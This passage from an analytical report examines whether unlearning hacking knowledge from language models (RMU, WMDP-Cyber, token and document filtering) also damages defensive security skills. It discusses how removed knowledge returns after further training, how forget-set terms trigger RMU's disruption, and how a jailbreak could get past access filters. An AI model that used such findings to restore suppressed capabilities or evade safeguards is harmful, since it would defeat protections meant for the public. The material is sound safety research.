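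Thaker and colleagues object that unlearning benchmarks test forgotten and retained knowledge in separate questions, while real questions often involve both. An engineer might ask whether to disable JTAG, a hardware testing interface, before selling a device. JTAG is one of the search terms for the cyber forget set, but the question is about protecting customers.

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives a biological example, the question of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine made from botulinum toxin, which can also serve as a weapon, so it is unclear how an unlearned model should respond. The BLUR benchmark is unrelated to the training method of the same name.

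BLUR includes simple mixed questions that join a WMDP question to an unrelated harmless one. One requires the model to explain an odd result from an experiment with norovirus DNA and also state Euler's theorem. BLUR then measures how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question the unlearned model still gives. The measure, ROUGE-L recall, is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, divided by the length of the original answer.

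On Zephyr-7B, asking both questions together lowered this score from 0.33 to 0.10 with SCRUB, from 0.19 to 0.06 with NPO, and from 0.23 to 0.06 with gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget text badly. Some of the drop may be unrelated to unlearning. Hu, Kale and colleagues don't give the original model's score on the joined questions, and in their printed example the original model also worded Euler's theorem quite differently when the questions came together. They removed both biology and hacking knowledge but took the hazardous questions only from biology and chemistry, so the effect of adding a hacking question is unknown.

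Their other test is more informative because it includes the ordinary score for comparison. It extends the experiment in which a single term from the forget text, "SARS-CoV-2", replaces a wrong answer in an MMLU question. Thaker and colleagues found that this lowered RMU's accuracy by about 28 points, to near chance, while the original model's accuracy generally rose. Hu, Kale and colleagues drew from a list of terms instead:

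| Method | Ordinary MMLU | With a term from the forget text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 61.0% | 49.7% |
| SCRUB | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 57.8% | 58.5% |
| NPO | 57.5% | 56.8% |

Only RMU did much worse. The fall was smaller than in Thaker and colleagues' test, which suggests that "SARS-CoV-2" is an unusually disruptive term. The other methods make the model less likely to produce words from the forget text, which may even help it rule out the inserted answer.

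An algebra question requires no knowledge of viruses, so shared content cannot explain this damage. The vocabulary must be triggering RMU's effect, which fits the view of Hu, Rostami and colleagues that RMU's effects are broad. The same trigger may explain part of the loss in computer security.

Researchers could check this by rewriting the computer security questions in plainer words, for example by replacing "buffer overflow" with "writing past the end of the reserved memory". They would also have to give the new versions to the original model, in case the rewording made the questions easier. If the unlearned model recovered most of its lost accuracy, it would still have the defensive knowledge, and the technical terms would have kept it from answering correctly. If its accuracy stayed near 45%, a reaction to particular words could not be the main cause of the drop.

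## What the scores do not measure

WMDP-Cyber and MMLU measure how often a model answers multiple-choice questions correctly. They do not test whether it can break into a system or repair one securely, which are the skills attackers and defenders need. The published scores also come from models that learned about hacking before unlearning it, so they are a poor guide to models that never saw the material.

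### A check for biology but not for hacking

Li and colleagues say they have shown empirically that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use. Their evidence is that Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the 122 withheld biology questions as on WMDP-Bio, and they report no such check for cybersecurity.

Even for biology, the check is narrow. The withheld questions were written through the same process and in the same format as the rest, so the result shows only that RMU lowers accuracy on more sensitive facts too. It does not show whether people would make less progress in a laboratory with the unlearned model. With 122 questions, a score of 31% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a gap of several points between the two sets could have gone unnoticed.

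Part of a WMDP score can also come from exam technique. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A stricter version of the test in the same paper drops every question that three language models had guessed correctly from the answer choices alone, which leaves 868 of the 1,273 questions.

A method that only stopped a model from noticing such clues would lower the model's score without removing any knowledge of biology. Choosing the longest answer probably works less well on WMDP-Cyber's code-reading exercises, where the answer is often a single value, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

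### From exam answers to working attacks

To attack a real program, an attacker has to find an input that the program mishandles, work out what the mistake allows, build an exploit and get it past the system's protections. If a model completes each of ten independent steps 90% of the time, it completes all ten 35% of the time. At 80% per step, it completes all ten only 11% of the time. Unlearning that made a model slightly less reliable at each step could therefore remove most of its practical skill while barely changing its exam score.

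An agent, which is a model that works through a task with tools, might still succeed at many attacks after its exam score has fallen to chance. It can run a command, read the error message and try again, and it can look up a command it has forgotten.

Chacko and Islam (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, give some evidence that a lack of written knowledge doesn't always limit an agent's performance. They re-analysed 180 runs of an agent on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a contestant attacks a practice system to recover a hidden string. The agent's documentation ranged from 591 to 36,001 tokens, and the longer versions added little. Across other fields, packages of written procedures raise success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Chacko and Islam think this agent needed them less because its tools quickly returned well-structured results that showed it what to correct. But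 they studied the effect of adding knowledge, and an agent that has lost knowledge it relied on could still do much worse.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives both exam scores and practical results for the same models. It compares Code World Model (CWM), Meta's open model for writing and analysing code, with three other open models. Meta used WMDP questions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and added three practical tests for cybersecurity:

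| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench puzzles solved, out of 40 | Guided Hack The Box steps completed | Meta's own exploit tasks solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% | 2 |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% | 2 |

The model with the lowest exam score solved the most puzzles in Cybench, a set from past hacking competitions, and the model with the highest exam score solved the fewest. The difference is only four puzzles, which could easily be luck. gpt-oss-120b also sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a puzzle, so its result may understate its skill.

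Hack The Box is a platform where security testers practise on vulnerable machines. Results there follow the exam scores more closely. The two models with the highest exam scores completed about 54% of the steps, and the others about 41%. This may be because Meta told the agent which kinds of flaw were present and what steps to take, and gave it the correct result whenever it failed a step so that it could move on. An early failure didn't ruin the later steps, so each step was more like a separate exam question.

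WMDP-Cyber does not test whether a model can manage a long sequence of steps or use debugging tools. None of the models took over any of the ten Hack The Box machines. A success rate of 54% per step would give only about a 2.5% chance of completing six independent steps without help. On Meta's own exploit tasks, the models had trouble managing long sequences and guessed when they should have used debugging tools.

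Four models are too few to establish how exam scores relate to attack skill, and none had undergone unlearning. But the mismatch on Cybench resembles the one between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, where the model with the higher exam score solved slightly fewer hacking challenges.

Two models can also be about equally good at finding flaws but differ in how well they exploit them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5, the company's stronger model for cybersecurity, on a test of both skills. According to figures reported by Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time and Mythos 5 80%, but Opus 5 built working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. WMDP-Cyber could hardly reveal such a difference, because it groups finding flaws with writing exploits and includes only very simple exploit-writing exercises.

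To measure how unlearning affects attack skill, researchers would need to give the same model practical tasks before and after unlearning. None of the studies discussed so far did this. Zephyr-7B, the model most of them used, would be a poor choice for this test because it would probably fail nearly all the tasks even before unlearning.

Scores from practical tests can also be hard to compare because the tests count successes differently. Meta gave each model ten attempts at a puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 Cybench challenges and averages the results of three runs, with up to three submitted answers per run. A model with a 20% chance of solving each puzzle in a single run would have an expected score of 20% under the averaging rule and 89% under the any-of-ten rule. A comparison of a model before and after knowledge removal would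 have to use one rule throughout.

Li and colleagues suggest that human experts could test a model more closely if it scores above some threshold on WMDP. They don't present the benchmark as a complete test of risk, and they warn that relying on it alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning. They also warn that a fixed set of questions can't cover new threats as they emerge. WMDP-Cyber is easier to defend as a first screen for a model's knowledge than as proof that unlearning has made a model safe.

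### Knowledge that comes back

A low score can also mean that the knowledge remains in the model but no longer affects its answers. Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called CUT to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, and then trained it further on the cyber forget set. Its WMDP-Cyber accuracy recovered. They concluded that CUT doesn't reduce the risk from models whose weights anyone can download, and they draw the same conclusion about RMU.

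The further training may have caused the recovery by teaching the hacking knowledge again, or by undoing a disruption that was hiding it. Hu and colleagues loosely estimate that the forget set covers 10% to 15% of the questions. This favours the second explanation, because text that covers so few of the questions could hardly teach the answers to all the rest. If the true coverage is closer to a third, relearning could account for more of the recovery.

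However, Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer of the RMU models, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information superficially.

The two findings can both be true. A probe reads activations, and RMU pushes the activations for hacking text towards the same random point, which leaves little for a probe to read in the later layers. In the earliest layers, the model may not have computed the answer yet. Knowledge stored in the weights of the later layers could remain intact and become usable again once further training removes the disruption.

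O'Brien and colleagues ran a cleaner test in biology by training models further on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, which redirects activations much as RMU does, quickly stopped working. Wikipedia text teaches almost nothing about biological weapons, so the models must still have had much of that knowledge after circuit breaking. The test did not cover RMU or hacking.

If unlearning mostly hides hacking knowledge rather than removing it, it may do the same to related defensive knowledge. Further training could then restore the 20 points that Zephyr-7B lost in computer security, but Li and colleagues don't report a computer security score after such training. Recovery would also be of limited use to defenders as a group, because anyone who can retrain the model could restore the attack knowledge too.

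Li and colleagues mainly consider models that users reach through a company's servers. The company can let customers train such a model on their own data, then apply unlearning again before putting it into service. This would block one way to recover the hidden knowledge. But if a security firm had trained the model on its own incident reports, the second round of unlearning might damage what the firm had added, a risk Li and colleagues don't discuss.

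### Defensive work remains untested

None of the unlearning studies discussed so far tested a model on threat intelligence, secure coding or fixing vulnerabilities. The closest substitutes are MMLU's computer security questions and Easley and Farquhar's test on general computing text, and neither involves doing defensive security work.

Such tests would not be hard to design. To test secure coding, researchers could ask a model for a function that handles untrusted input and scan the code for known kinds of flaws. To test repair, they could give it a flawed program and check whether its patch stops the exploit without breaking anything else. Threat intelligence is the work of finding out who is attacking and how, so researchers might give the model an incident report and ask which technique the intruder used.

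Removing hacking knowledge might harm the three kinds of work to different degrees. It could harm secure coding least, because a programmer can learn to check an input's length without knowing how to exploit a missing check. It could harm threat intelligence most, because incident reports are full of attack terms. Ling and colleagues found that RMU models scored little better than chance on harmless questions that followed a WMDP example. A model that fails this way might be useless for reading incident reports even if it retained the relevant facts.

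Multiple-choice scores can also understate practical damage. A model that produces only noise still gets about 25% on a four-choice exam, but it would repair no programs. Zephyr-7B scored 45% in computer security after RMU, but this score doesn't show whether the model could still write a usable patch.

Some researchers think defenders need attack skills. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that securing future systems requires investment in AI with offensive abilities. On this view, unlearning would harm defenders even if it preserved every fact in a defensive textbook. Such agents are hard to train, according to the paper, partly because attack and defence both require specialist tools. Most existing agents haven't learned to use these tools and tend to fall back on common command-line and search tools. An exam that gives the model no tools can't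 show whether unlearning has affected its ability to use them.

### Full access for approved defenders

Li and colleagues propose giving vetted defenders the original model. This is a form of structured access, in which the provider has to verify who the users are and what they intend to do. As a precedent, they cite OpenAI, which gave outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails.

This reduces the harm, but it doesn't make unlearning more precise. It also works only while the provider controls the original weights.

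Anthropic now runs a system of this kind, using filters instead of unlearning. Insurance Journal (June 2026) reported that the company was releasing one model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, blocks requests related to cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Approved groups get Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards. Both versions use the same underlying model, so the blocking doesn't damage its knowledge. But the public version still contains the hacking knowledge, and a jailbreak that gets past the filters could expose it.

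Filters can also separate uses that unlearning would struggle to separate. For Opus 5, Anthropic allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks similar searches of compiled programs, which it considers more likely to come from attackers. It also blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. WMDP-Cyber includes exercises in reading both source code and assembly, so an unlearning method that aims for chance accuracy on the whole set treats both skills as hazardous. Anthropic expects Opus 5's filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. A company can loosen its filters without retraining the model, whereas less restrictive unlearning would require a new version of the weights.

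Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three levels of access for vetted defenders: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Each gives access to advanced models with fewer blocks. Individual researchers can apply only for the Defense level. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation that seeks Specialized Access. The company aims to answer applications within seven business days. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

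The page also lists work that doesn't require approval, such as reviewing code for security, patching known flaws and sorting through security alerts. Malware analysis is often defensive but may trigger the filters. The list could be a starting point for testing unlearned models, since a public model should still be able to do the tasks on it.

Anthropic has also tried to limit hacking skill during training. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the company experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities relative to its other abilities. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic avoided training on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic thinks is probably because the model is more capable in general. Leaving out cyber tasks is much milder than unlearning, because the model can still learn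 about hacking from its other training text.

### Models that never saw the material

Developers can try to remove hazardous text from the training data before they train a model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used another language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP-Bio forget set, then flagged training documents that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

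The weak version of the filter worked the same way in the main phase. In the final phase, a classifier checked each flagged document, and the filter removed only those classified as hazardous, or 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models didn't get less training.

The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. Their accuracy on hazardous biology fell to chance when the test presented each possible answer separately. When it presented all four together, they scored higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, so by that measure filtering removed less knowledge. However, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the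 older safeguards could withstand.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on 1,000 new biology questions. The researchers suggest that a company could offer structured access by giving trusted users a database of dual-use material that the model can consult. A security firm could in principle use a filtered model with a library of attack reports in the same way, provided the model had learned enough to understand them.

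Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They aimed to remove medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in educational web text. Neither version of the method trained the model to predict these tokens. One version left them in the input, and the stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

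Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the stricter version of token filtering left the model as weak at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering whole documents, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the computation. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, but lost only a little accuracy in biology and none in more distant subjects.

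The researchers also compared filtering with RMU by training the models further on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the RMU model needed about a thirteenth as much text as the model with hidden tokens, and two thirds as much as the document-filtered model. This is further evidence that RMU hides much of the knowledge it targets.

Neither study filtered hacking text or tested cybersecurity. Medicine and biology may also be easier to tell apart than attack and defence, because they differ in subject matter. Rathi and Radford note that a word such as "virus" can belong to virology or computer security, depending on context. A classifier can tell which from the surrounding words. Deciding whether a description of a buffer overflow should count as attack or defence is harder, because the same sentence could appear in a guide to either.

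Token filtering might still suit cybersecurity better than document filtering. A long guide to repairing a flaw may contain a single command that exploits it. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole guide, whereas a token filter could hide the command and keep the explanation.

### Two sources of damage

The loss that researchers measure after unlearning has two parts. Let *a* be accuracy on some test of defensive knowledge. Take a model *M* trained on all the text, a model *N* trained on the same text without the hacking material, and a model *U* made by applying unlearning to *M*. Then

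$$a(M) - a(U) = \big[a(M) - a(N)\big] + \big[a(N) - a(U)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the hacking text contributed to defensive knowledge. The second is the difference between leaving the text out and trying to remove its effects afterwards. WMDP studies measure only the sum, because they don't train *N*.

The published scores therefore don't show how much of Zephyr-7B's 20-point loss in computer security would have occurred if the hacking text had simply been left out of training. Leaving it out might have lowered the score by only 5 points, with the other 15 coming from side effects of RMU. It might also have lowered the score by 30 points, in which case RMU did less harm because it left some of the defensive knowledge in place.

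Editing a trained model to remove hacking knowledge probably has side effects. RMU disrupts activations that harmless text also uses, and single words from the forget set can trigger the disruption. A model trained without hacking text avoids this because it builds its internal features from the remaining text, so it should handle ordinary questions about passwords or network settings normally. Filtering the training data would therefore be less damaging than editing.

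But filtering the training data can also remove much more than unlearning does. A cyber filter that worked like the strong one in *Deep Ignorance* would discard every document containing two terms such as "fuzzing" and "network sniffing". It would remove many lessons for defenders along with the guides for attackers, and the model would never learn what they had in common. Unlearning starts with a model already trained on all of this text, and RMU changes only three of its layers, so some of the shared knowledge may survive.

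The makers of security assistants evidently value this material. *RedSage* (2026) describes a language model for cybersecurity work, with 28,637 documents selected as high-quality training text. Besides defensive frameworks and software manuals, these include write-ups of penetration tests, hacking techniques and examples of attack payloads. The team also trained a ModernBERT classifier to find more cybersecurity text for the model in a large collection, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier from the same family to find biology text and remove it. Measuring how much the attack material helps with defence would require comparing *RedSage* with a version trained without it.

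For biology, O'Brien and colleagues trained all three kinds of model, with circuit breaking as the unlearning method. Filtering and circuit breaking both had only minor effects on general knowledge. But their biology measure covers only high school and college biology, and leaves out virology because it overlaps so much with WMDP-Bio. Their results therefore don't show whether filtering preserves knowledge of virology, the subject RMU damaged most. They have released their models, so others could measure this. An equivalent experiment for cybersecurity would need a new set of models trained with and without hacking text.

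It is also possible that filtering would do little harm to defenders because it would remove little hacking skill. Much of what a model needs to find a flaw in source code may come from ordinary programming text, which no developer would want to discard. Opus 5's results are consistent with this. Without any training on cyber tasks, it came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but it remained far behind at exploiting them, which is the more clearly offensive skill. Unlearning is meant to achieve roughly this division, although the two models may differ in many other ways that could explain these results.
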